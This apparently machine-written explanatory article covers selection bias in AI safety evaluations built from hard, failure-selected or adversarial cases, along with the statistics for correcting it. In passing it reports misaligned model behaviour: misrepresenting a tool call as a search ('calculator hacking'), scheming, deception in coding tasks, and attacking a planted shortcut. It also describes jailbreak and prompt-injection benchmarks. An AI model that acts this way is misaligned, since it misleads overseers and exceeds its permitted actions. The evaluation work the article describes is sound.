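# Selection bias in evaluations built from adversarially chosen test cases

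## What an evaluation estimates and how choosing hard cases changes it

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of inputs, the model's outputs, and a rule for judging those outputs. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the share of harmful requests handled safely. Developers publish these numbers in documents called system cards when they release a model, and readers tend to treat them as information about how the model will behave in use. How well the numbers predict that behavior depends on where the inputs came from. Many current tests consist of inputs chosen because a model had failed on them, because models or human judges disagreed about them, or because someone found them while deliberately looking for problems. Selection bias is the error that arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the quantity being studied.

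### Two averages

Suppose a grader marks each of a model's outputs as either a failure or acceptable. The grading rule could be a written policy, a reference answer, or another model with instructions. Once the rule is fixed, the model's output on each input *x* has some probability *f(x)* of being marked a failure, because models usually generate text with some randomness and the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. The failure rate is the average of *f(x)* over a mix of inputs, which must be stated for the rate to have a definite value.

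Two mixes matter here. The target distribution is the mix about which someone wants to make a claim, and for a chat assistant this is usually production traffic, the real conversations that users have with the deployed model. The test distribution is the mix from which the evaluators in fact drew their cases. If *p(x)* is the probability of an input under the target distribution and *q(x)* its probability under the test distribution, then

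target failure rate = Σ *p(x) f(x)*

test failure rate = Σ *q(x) f(x)*

The model and the grading rule are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Let *r(x)* = *q(x)/p(x)* be the weight the test gives an input relative to its weight in deployment. As long as every test input could also occur in deployment, the test rate is the average of *r(x) f(x)* over the target distribution. Since *r(x)* itself averages to one, the test rate minus the target rate is the covariance of *r* and *f* over that distribution. A test can therefore over-represent some inputs without being biased. For example, a test with far too many cooking questions still gives the right failure rate if the model fails on cooking as often as on everything else. The test overstates the failure rate when *r* and *f* are positively correlated, and picking cases *because* a model failed on them is about the surest way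 to cause this.

Adding more cases from the same mix reduces the random error but not the selection bias, and a confidence interval accounts only for the random error.

Even if an evaluation's inputs perfectly matched those in deployment, a model's test score could still differ from its performance there. One reason is the strictness of the grading rule. In its system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, to catch a wider variety of failures. Many of the responses it flagged on drug use actively discouraged the use but gave too much procedural detail. Another reason is the unit of counting. For hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports both the percentage of individual claims that contain an error and the percentage of responses that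 contain at least one. OpenAI also tests the model for disallowed content without the surrounding safeguards that users would encounter.

The same framework applies to reward models. Developers train a reward model to score responses by how good people would judge them, then use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The usual test gives the reward model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled "better". Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the response labelled "better" higher than the other. Here a case is a pair, a failure is a pair ranked in the wrong order, and the target distribution is the mix of pairs that the reward model will have to rank in use.

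### Four ways of choosing cases

Evaluators can choose by a feature of the input. One of the hallucination sets in the GPT-5.5 Instant card consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, on the ground that errors there cost users most. Nobody has to run a model to see that a prompt is about tax law, so a sample of such prompts can in principle give a fair estimate for tax-law prompts, even though it gives a poor one for traffic as a whole. (The word "difficult" is a second filter, and a less innocent one.)

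They can also choose cases where a model was seen to fail. Another set in the same card holds conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Similarly, OpenAI says it built its main tests of disallowed content, the Production Benchmarks, around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This makes the selection depend on what a model did, and therefore on *f* itself.

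Selection by disagreement means running several models, or asking several annotators, and keeping the cases on which they disagree. When two reward models disagree about which of two responses is better, exactly one of them matches the label. On a set made up entirely of their disagreements, their accuracies must therefore add up to 100%, however good or bad the models are. Two reward models that each rank 95% of everyday pairs correctly will average 50% on such a set. If the human annotators disagree, the label itself is in doubt, and some of the measured error may come from incorrect labels.

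Finally, hard cases can come from search or optimisation, where a person or a program keeps trying until something works. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse) came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Another test in that card showed the model a simulated message board full of improper instructions, and OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to draw out the behaviour it was looking for. Search can produce inputs that no user would ever send, for which *p(x)* is practically zero. Their failure rate is almost useless for estimating the rate in ordinary use, though it may be very useful for judging what a determined attacker could do.

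Adversarial selection means choosing test cases by failure, by disagreement or by search, and a hard-case set is a test set built in any of these ways. In practice, these methods are often combined. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, built a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. According to Anthropic, contestants first searched for attacks that worked, and Gray Swan then removed duplicates and selected on observed failure, keeping 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one target model to others.

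### A worked example

Imagine a deployed model that meets two kinds of input. Ordinary inputs make up 99.9% of traffic, and the model fails on 0.01% of them. Hard inputs make up the other 0.1%, and the model fails on 20% of those. The true failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

Now an evaluator builds a test that is half ordinary and half hard. The expected score is

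0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

The test rate is about 330 times the deployment rate, entirely because hard inputs have 50% of the weight in the test and 0.1% in deployment. The grading is correct, and the model behaves identically in both settings on any given input.

Choosing hard cases also changes the mix of failures. In a million conversations, this model would fail about 300 times, roughly 200 times on hard inputs and 100 times on ordinary ones. In the test, only about one in 2,000 failures comes from an ordinary input. An engineer who read the failed test cases would conclude that ordinary inputs were fine and miss a third of the failures users encounter.

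Someone who knew the two shares could undo the distortion by weighting each test case according to how common its kind is in deployment. This is harder with real traffic than in the example, because real traffic doesn't come sorted into kinds with known shares.

### Why evaluators do it anyway

The alternative, a random sample of traffic, is often nearly useless for finding failures. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the deployment above would contain no failures about 74% of the time. To collect 100 failures, the evaluator would have to grade about 333,000 outputs, compared with 1,000 using the half-hard test. When grading requires a physician or a security specialist, that difference probably determines whether anyone does the study.

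Even very large samples can miss the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays recent user conversations with a new model in place of the old one, which keeps the test distribution close to the target. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million, so the company still uses adversarial tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

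Tests also become less informative as models improve. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. OpenAI introduced the harder Production Benchmarks to recover that signal and told readers to expect lower scores on them. This seems a good reason to build a hard set, but it ties the difficulty of the test to the progress of the models. The score then depends partly on when the evaluators last made the test harder.

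### When the score is too low

A hard-case score is a pessimistic bound on performance in ordinary use only if the test's inputs are the worst ones for the model now under test.

Suppose the developer replaces the model in the same deployment with a successor trained heavily on the known failures. The new model fails on hard inputs only 0.01% of the time, the same rate as on ordinary ones. It also has a new web tool, which it misuses 2% of the time on a routine kind of request that makes up 5% of traffic. The evaluators built the test before the tool existed, so it contains no such requests. The test failure rate drops from 10% to 0.01%, while the deployment failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.11%. The test overstated the old model's deployment failure rate 330-fold, and it understates the new model's 11-fold.

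GPT-5.1 developed a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's analysis of about 1.3 million conversations, and the only new kind the company identified in them. Hardly anyone writing adversarial prompts would have thought of it. OpenAI says that realistic contexts can bring out behaviours that narrower test sets may never reveal.

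Attack sets become outdated in a similar way. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist those patterns but remain open to new ones. As a partial precaution, half the prompts in each of the Astra card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so a good score on that half cannot come simply from training on the same attacker's output.

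### Three claims a test can support

People use test results to claim that a certain failure exists, that one model is better than another, or that failures occur at a certain rate. Selecting hard cases weakens some of these claims much more than others.

A claim that a model can do something holds under almost any method of selecting test cases. If a model gave dangerous instructions in response to a prompt, it can do so, however long it took to find that prompt. But the grading can still be wrong. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to errors by the automatic grader, which had marked some tactful redirections as failures.

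Selection bias can still undermine a claim that a failure does *not* exist. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and planted a tempting shortcut in the test's own infrastructure. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers two planted services during unusually hard challenges.

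Developers mostly use hard sets to compare models, and these comparisons fall in between. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports the scores of earlier models to help show relative performance. One danger is that the selection affects the models unequally. If two models each fail on a different 1% of inputs, with no overlap, a test made of the first model's failures gives the first a failure rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, although they fail equally often overall. The same bias occurs in real cases, in milder form. OpenAI says that it expected its older models to score worse on the fixed jailbreak set because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models. Anthropic considered the asymmetry in the Gray Swan benchmark serious enough that it now leaves out models that the contestants had targeted.

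It is hard to know how large this effect is in any given test. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI gave Claude a set of multi-turn prompts, word for word, that human red-teamers had found by working against particular OpenAI models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the prompts were aimed at its own models. But OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal and lying about it), almost all of them developed against its smaller reasoning models, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Selecting cases against one model doesn't always put that model at a visible disadvantage, but it leaves readers unable to tell how much of a difference, or of an absence of difference, is real.

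Even a test that targets neither model can put them in the wrong order. Keep the deployment from the worked example, call its original model A, and add a model B that is better on hard inputs and worse on ordinary ones:

| | Failure rate, ordinary inputs | Failure rate, hard inputs | Failure rate in deployment | Failure rate on the half-hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |
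| Model B | 0.05% | 10% | 0.06% | 5% |

B fails half as often as A on the test but twice as often in deployment. If one model is at least as good as the other on *every* kind of input, changing the mix of inputs cannot reverse their ranking, so a comparison is safest when the evaluators report results for each kind of input and these all favor the same model.

Selection bias fully affects claims about rates. A tempting correction is to divide the score by a constant, as OpenAI does in a fairness test that looks for harmful stereotypes in how a model answers users with typically male or typically female names. The test uses more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI describes these prompts as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic, so it divides the score by 10 and reports the result as the expected difference in biased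 answers. For GPT-5.5 Instant the result was 0.0101, which means the undivided score was about 0.10.

Dividing the test rate by a fixed factor is better than reporting the raw rate, but it assumes that the same factor fits every model. In the table, the ratio of test rate to deployment rate is about 330 for model A and about 84 for model B. An evaluator who calculated the factor from A and applied it to B would estimate B's deployment rate at 0.015%, a quarter of the true figure.

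### The warnings that developers print

The companies that build the tests already know this. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes beside the results on its hard prompts, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The GPT-5.5 Instant card from four months earlier contains the same sentence. The Astra card includes similar notes with its results for users under 18, for the fixed jailbreak set and for deception in coding tasks. For the conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, OpenAI also gives the direction of the bias, saying it expects the error rates to be much higher than the true rates in production.

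OpenAI gives a similar warning in the write-up of the 2025 joint exercise, saying that the tests put models in environments designed to be difficult and that readers should not take the results as "directly representative of real-world misbehavior". OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) make the point more generally in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, saying that hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts may be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

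OpenAI was less clear in the GPT-5 card of August 2025, where it called the conversations in its Production Benchmarks "representative of production data" and, a few lines later, said that it had designed the set to be more challenging. A reader could easily have taken the first phrase to mean that the scores described typical use. In later cards, OpenAI used the phrase "challenging examples from production data", which is much more accurate.

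Apart from the factor of ten in the fairness test, though, these warnings don't give the size of the gap. A reader who learns that a 10% error rate is unrepresentative still can't tell whether the rate in traffic is 3% or 0.03%. OpenAI has since checked its hard prompts against what happened after release. It found that, for behaviours whose frequency changed markedly with a new model, the hard prompts predicted the eventual rate substantially worse than replayed conversations did.

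## Statistical theory of estimates made after selecting observed failures

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them raises the measured failure rate for two reasons. First, the chosen prompts are harder than average, which is the difference between test and target distributions described above. Second, some of them are easy prompts on which the model happened to produce one bad output. The model would rarely fail on these again, so the measured rate overstates how often it fails even on the chosen prompts. Post-selection inference, the branch of statistics that deals with this second problem, keeps estimates and intervals valid when the same data helped decide what to estimate.

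### Regression to the mean in a pool of prompts

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, a model has a 0.5% chance of failing each of 9,900 prompts and a 50% chance of failing each of the other 100. An evaluator runs every prompt once and keeps the ones the model fails. The resulting hard-case set has about 100 prompts, including about 50 that the model rarely fails (9,900 × 0.005) and about 50 that it fails half the time (100 × 0.5).

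In the run that selected them, these prompts have a failure rate of 100%, because the evaluator kept nothing else. If the evaluator runs the same model on them again, the expected rate is

(49.5 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.5) / 99.5 ≈ 25%

and in the whole pool it is 99.5 / 10,000, or about 1%.

The drop from 100% to 25% is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one when chance contributed to the first. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average. The remaining gap, from 25% to 1%, is a real difference in difficulty. How the total divides between the two depends on how much prompts differ. A prompt enters the set with probability *f*, its own failure rate, so the expected rate on a rerun is the average of *f*² over the pool divided by the average of *f*, which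 equals

mean of *f* + (variance of *f* / mean of *f*).

If every prompt had the same failure rate, the variance across prompts would be zero and the failure rate on the rerun would fall to the pool average, whereas it would stay at 100% if each prompt either always or never failed.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a programme's success when there is no comparison group. The same mistake can happen when a developer tries to fix a model. An update that changes nothing will still see failures on the set fall from about 100 to about 25, which looks like a 75% improvement. The comparison group here is the old model, run again on the same prompts. Prompts that passed the first run have the opposite bias and make the model look more reliable than it is. About 50 of them are fragile, and the prompts that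 passed will fail about 0.75% of the time in the next run.

If a second model also fails on about 1% of the pool, but its failures are independent of the first model's, it will fail on about 1% of the set. The first model failed on 100% of the set when it was built and fails on 25% in a rerun. The two models are equally good, so the rerun only partly corrects the set's unfairness to the first model. It removes the bad luck from that model's score, but the prompts are still ones the model is especially likely to fail. Experiments with test sets filtered against one model have measured this handicap.

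Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) give a real example in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the first run, 790 had at least one in the longer run. The average over an unselected set is therefore stable, while the list of failing prompts depends heavily on how many times each prompt is run.

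Grading also introduces some luck. One of the two authors scored 200 responses without seeing the automatic judge's labels, and disagreed with about 19% of those the judge had marked as failures. Selecting cases marked as failures also selects for such mistakes. Reruns will remove the judge's random mistakes, but not those it makes every time.

### The winner's curse

Evaluators often select whole categories instead of single prompts. Suppose a team tests 50 categories of request with 200 prompts each and reports the worst one. If the true failure rate is 5% in every category, the worst category's observed rate will average nearly 9%, and the usual 95% confidence interval around the observed rate will exclude the true 5% about 46% of the time.

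Estimates made after selecting observed failures are subject to the winner's curse. The top entry in a ranking of noisy scores is usually there partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its true value. The same reasoning applies when the top entry is the test case that fails most often. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that the ordinary estimate for the best-looking option is biased upward whatever the true values are, and that the bias grows with the number of options. The bias is small only when one option is far ahead of the rest.

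Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which at the time compared 173 models on 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To estimate the error, they drew many smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again in each, and recorded how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. The correction is the average excess, rescaled to the full number of tasks. As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error for the top-ranked model from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping the test private wouldn't help,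 because the error comes from the small number of tasks and not from leaked answers.

The bias can be even larger when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate). A developer who accepts any change with a positive measured effect will accept this one about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect exceeds the true one by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard error.

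### Fresh reruns

The simplest remedy is to use the selection run only to choose prompts. The evaluator then fixes the set, reruns every prompt on every model in the comparison, and reports only the new results. For a set of 100 prompts, this requires generating and grading 100 more outputs per model, and the average still has a standard error of about 4 points.

Finding out *which* prompts are fragile takes more runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run mislabels 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and that 98% reliability requires ten or more runs. Keeping only prompts that fail twice requires fewer runs. In the example, this leaves about 25 prompts, nearly all of them fragile, and a third run gives a failure rate of almost 50%. However, it also removes three quarters of the fragile prompts.

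Overwriting the original results with the rerun results is a mistake. If the evaluator reruns only the failures and counts a prompt as failed only when it fails again, the pool's failure rate will appear to be 0.25%, a quarter of the true rate, because the evaluator didn't rerun the prompts that passed, some of which would have failed the second time.

Reruns help only to the extent that outputs vary. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeated runs of tool-calling tasks added almost no information after a small initial check. Rewording the prompts changed results roughly 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning them, depending on the model. Refusals may be less stable, as *The Instability of Safety* reports a flip rate of 7.8% even at temperature 0. If a prompt fails every time as worded,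 the failure may still depend on chance features of the wording, and the useful fresh sample is then a set of paraphrases or new prompts of the same kind.

### Splitting the data

To estimate the failure rate of the worst category, the evaluator can divide the prompts at random before looking at any results, choose the category using one half and estimate its failure rate on the other. The second half had no influence on the choice, so an ordinary estimate and confidence interval are valid. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, say the method is popular largely because even a non-expert can see why it works.

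Splitting the prompts in half has two drawbacks. With 100 prompts per category instead of 200, the standard error of the final estimate grows by about 40%, and the team is more likely to pick a category that isn't the worst. The two halves must also be independent. If the prompts include 20 rewordings of one successful attack, a random split will put some in each half, and the results from the two halves will share some of the same random error. All the rewordings of an attack therefore have to go in the same half.

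Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested splitting on a common form of selection, the search for the prompt that gets the best score out of a model, using eleven open models and exam questions in mathematics and law. Reporting the winning prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it overstated the result by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. A single split removed some of this bias but added so much noise that the typical error on the law questions was larger than with no split. The paper's own procedure repeats the split ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. Its average error was at most 0.2 points. The comparison somewhat favors this procedure, because the reference values assume the same weighting rule, while the other methods pick a single winner.

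### Conditioning on the selection

Data splitting discards more information than it needs to. Fithian and colleagues propose using all the data, but analyzing how it would be distributed given that it led to the selection. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their opening example, researchers test an effect only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, and then apply the usual 5% test. They will declare 16% of the truly zero effects they test to be real. Reducing this to 5% requires raising the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41.

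The same idea corrects an estimate. Suppose *X* is normally distributed around a true value *μ* with variance one, and an evaluator reports it only if it exceeds 2. Among the reported results, the probability density at *x* is

φ(*x* − *μ*) / [1 − Φ(2 − *μ*)], for *x* > 2,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. The denominator is the chance that the result gets reported at all. It depends on *μ*, and ordinary estimation ignores it. The conditional maximum likelihood estimate is the *μ* that makes the observed result most probable under this density. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

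*x* = *μ* + φ(2 − *μ*) / [1 − Φ(2 − *μ*)].

The right-hand side is the average of all reported results when the true value is *μ*, so the method picks the *μ* that makes this average equal the observed result. For *x* = 2.5 the solution is about 0.87, since φ(1.13) ≈ 0.211, the upper tail beyond 1.13 is about 0.129, and 0.87 + 0.211/0.129 ≈ 2.5. If a team reports a category only when its failure rate is more than two standard errors above the average, and the standard error is one percentage point, a category that appears 2.5 points worse than average gets a corrected estimate of about 0.87 points.

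The size of the correction depends strongly on how close the result is to the cutoff:

| Observed value | Conditional maximum likelihood estimate |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | −7.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 2.48 |
| 4.0 | 3.94 |

Results well above the cutoff need hardly any correction. Just above it, the corrected estimate becomes absurd, because a result that barely qualified is about equally compatible with a wide range of low true values. The interval shows this better than the point estimate. For an observed 2.5, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5, while an equal-tailed conditional interval runs from about −5.0 to 4.3. The choice of estimator also matters. The median-unbiased estimate, the kind Andrews and colleagues use for winners, is equally likely to be too high or too low, and would be about 1.43 here.

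If a prompt entered the set because it failed its only run, the probability of a failure given selection is 100% whatever the prompt's true failure rate, so the data contain no information about that rate. If each prompt is run five times and kept if it fails at least once, some information remains. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is about 36% instead of 40% for a prompt that failed two of its five runs, and zero for a prompt that failed only one.

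Conditioning also requires the evaluator to know the selection rule and state it mathematically. An evaluator can do this for a rule such as "more than two standard errors above average", but not when the team chose the examples that struck them as most worrying.

### Simultaneous intervals

Informal selection calls for a different method. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) addresses regression, where analysts try many combinations of explanatory variables and settle on one for reasons they could not fully write down. Its method widens the confidence intervals until there is a 95% probability that the intervals for all the estimates the analyst might have reported contain their true values at once. This guarantee holds however the analyst chose among the estimates.

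For the 50 categories, this means using about 3.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. A worst category with an observed rate of 8.75% gets an interval of roughly 2% to 15%, which includes the true 5%. Every interval is about two thirds wider, even for a category so far ahead of the others that it needed no correction. The point estimate for the worst category is still 8.75%. In the regression problem, the width can grow as slowly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of variables or as fast as the square root of the number of variables.

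*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) applies the idea to choosing among language models. With *K* models and *J* kinds of prompt, it computes an exact binomial interval for each of the *JK* success rates and allots each interval 1/*JK* of the total error. But the evaluator must know how many options there were, and an outsider often doesn't. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that a public auditor cannot see the scores of candidates that a developer tried and dropped. Nor can an auditor see the results for categories that a red team examined but left out of its report.

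Andrews and colleagues compared the conditional and simultaneous approaches by simulation for 2, 10 and 50 options. Conditional intervals were typically shorter when the leading option was more than about four standard errors ahead. When the options were close, conditional intervals could be much longer, and their average length is infinite. This is a serious drawback because categories of failure will often be close. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which starts from a simultaneous interval with a very high confidence level and then conditions both on the selection and on the true value lying inside that interval. The hybrid interval can never be longer than the initial one, and with 10 or 50 options its median length was below that of the ordinary simultaneous interval in every case they tried. However, the hybrid guarantees its coverage only on average over the options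 that might have won, not for each particular winner.

### When each test depends on the last result

These methods assume a single round of selection, but in practice developers consult the same test set for months and change the model in response. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from a fixed random sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes *m* questions in advance, a sample whose size grows with the logarithm of *m* is enough, because each average is reliable and the small chances of error add up slowly. That argument fails when the questions depend on earlier answers, because the analyst can end up asking about chance features of the sample. With plain averages, the required sample size can then grow in proportion to *m*.

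Using fresh data for every question would solve the problem, but the amount of data needed would grow in proportion to the number of questions, *m*. Adding random noise to each answer reduces that growth to about the square root of *m*, because the noise limits how much the analyst can learn about any single case and so makes the sample's peculiarities hard to exploit. A more elaborate scheme needs much less data in theory but is too slow to compute. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turns this approach into a working tool, a reserved test set that analysts can consult only through an algorithm that controls what they learn.

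It is less clear how much damage ordinary reuse does. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle competitions, where entries often scored worse on a final, unused test set than on the one competitors had been submitting to. But a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this finding may not extend to tests that report many scores. Most submissions reveal little when a leaderboard tracks only the best overall score, but with scores for several tasks, a submission can be best in many ways, and each new best reveals more. They attacked four language model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. When the feedback was a single overall score, the attacker came first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. With task-by-task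 feedback, this rose to 95%. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

When a tester writes each prompt after reading the last answer, the sample is adaptive. The prompts are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the share that failed does not estimate a rate for any stated mix of inputs, and the standard binomial interval is no longer valid. Stopping rules add further bias. If a tester draws prompts at random from a pool with a 1% failure rate, stops at the first failure and reports one failure in *N* attempts, the reported rate will average 4.7%. Giving up early biases the estimate downward. If a tester abandons any category that passes its first 20 prompts, they will record no failures in about 36% of the categories with a true failure rate of 5%.

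*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes audits whose guarantees can hold even when the tester chooses each prompt after seeing earlier results. The audits use e-values, which work like the bankroll of a gambler who bets against a claim. Suppose the claim is that no prompt the tester might choose has a failure rate above 1%. The bankroll starts at 1 and is multiplied by, say, 9.91 after each failure and 0.91 after each pass. If the claim is true, the bankroll cannot grow on average, whichever prompt the tester picks next, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop at any time and reject the claim at the 5% level if the bankroll has reached 20, which would happen with two failures in the first 18 prompts. Few models could satisfy this claim when the tester is free to search for failures, so rejecting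 it means little. The test is more informative if the tester chooses only the category and the prompt is drawn at random, since the claim can then be about the category's average failure rate.

### What the corrected rate describes

A corrected estimate still applies only to the selected cases or categories. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, the model's true failure rate on the 100 selected prompts is about 25%, and that rate is all the corrections can recover. If the pool also contained 990,000 prompts on which the model never fails, the selecting run would produce the same 100 failures and the rerun would give the same 25%, but the pool's failure rate would drop from 1% to 0.01%. The two pools therefore cannot be told apart from the hard-case set.

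Inferring the pool's properties from the selected set requires knowing each prompt's probability of inclusion, which importance weights use. The evaluator in the example had this information at the start. If the pool was a random sample of deployment traffic, 100 failures in 10,000 runs gave an unbiased estimate of the deployment failure rate. No correction was needed until someone saved the failures and discarded the count of passes.

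## Statistical theory of reweighting test results to deployment

An evaluator who knows how likely each input was to enter a test can use the results to estimate the deployment failure rate, even if most of the test cases are hard. The evaluator weights each result by how common its input is in deployment relative to the test. Survey statisticians have corrected for unequal sampling this way since the 1940s.

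### The weighted estimate

As before, *p(x)* is the probability of an input in deployment, *q(x)* its probability in the test, and *f(x)* the model's failure rate on it. The importance weight of an input is *w(x)* = *p(x)/q(x)*. If the evaluator draws *n* inputs from the test distribution and records *y* = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the weighted estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w(xᵢ) yᵢ*

The expected value of each term is Σ *q(x)* · [*p(x)/q(x)*] · *f(x)*, which simplifies to Σ *p(x) f(x)*, the target failure rate. In the worked example where half the test inputs are hard, an ordinary input has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and a hard input has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. One failure on an ordinary input therefore counts as much as about 1,000 failures on hard ones.

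Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows *q(x)* or can estimate it. Every input on which the model could fail in deployment must also have some chance of being tested, a condition called overlap. Finally, the model must fail on a given input as often in the test as in deployment, because the derivation uses the same *f(x)* for both.

Evaluators often start from a fixed pool of *N* inputs, such as a month of logged conversations, and draw a sample from it without replacement. Each input then has an inclusion probability *πᵢ*, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

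(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ/πᵢ*, summed over the sampled inputs.

An input with a 1-in-50 chance of selection represents 50 inputs. The estimate is unbiased because each input contributes *yᵢ/πᵢ* with probability *πᵢ* and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is *yᵢ*.

The self-normalised form, also called the Hájek estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ *wᵢ yᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The self-normalised estimate needs the weights only up to a constant factor and, unlike the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, can never exceed 100%. It has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares the two estimates on language models that classify computer code. On one task, when a measure of the model's uncertainty guided the sampling, the typical error was 35 percentage points for Horvitz-Thompson and 6 for the self-normalised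 estimate, with samples drawn the same way for both. When the other measures guided the sampling on that task, the two were much closer, and Horvitz-Thompson was sometimes better.

Stratification is the simplest form of reweighting. The evaluator sorts the pool into groups (strata) by something known before grading, samples at random within each, and adds up the groups' failure rates weighted by their shares of the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the strata and divides the tests among them, provided each stratum gets at least one test. Badly chosen strata only make the estimate less precise. But the sampling within each stratum must be random. If a red team writes 200 medical prompts, multiplying their failure rate by the medical share of traffic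 doesn't correct the selection bias, because those prompts aren't a random sample of medical conversations.

### How much precision reweighting buys

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example runs 1,000 tests, 500 on ordinary inputs and 500 on hard ones. Reweighting removes the bias, so the 10% test score becomes an estimate that averages 0.03%. Its variance is

Σ *W*² *f*(1 − *f*) / *n*

where each stratum has a share *W* of deployment, a failure rate *f* and *n* tests. The ordinary inputs contribute 0.999² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 500, or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. The hard inputs contribute 0.001² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is some 600 times less. The standard error comes to about 0.045%, hardly better than a plain random sample of the same size and larger than the rate itself.

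| Design, 1,000 tests | Hard inputs tested | Standard error (true rate 0.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | about 1 | 0.055% |
| Half hard, reweighted | 500 | 0.045% |
| Best split, reweighted | about 39 | 0.033% |

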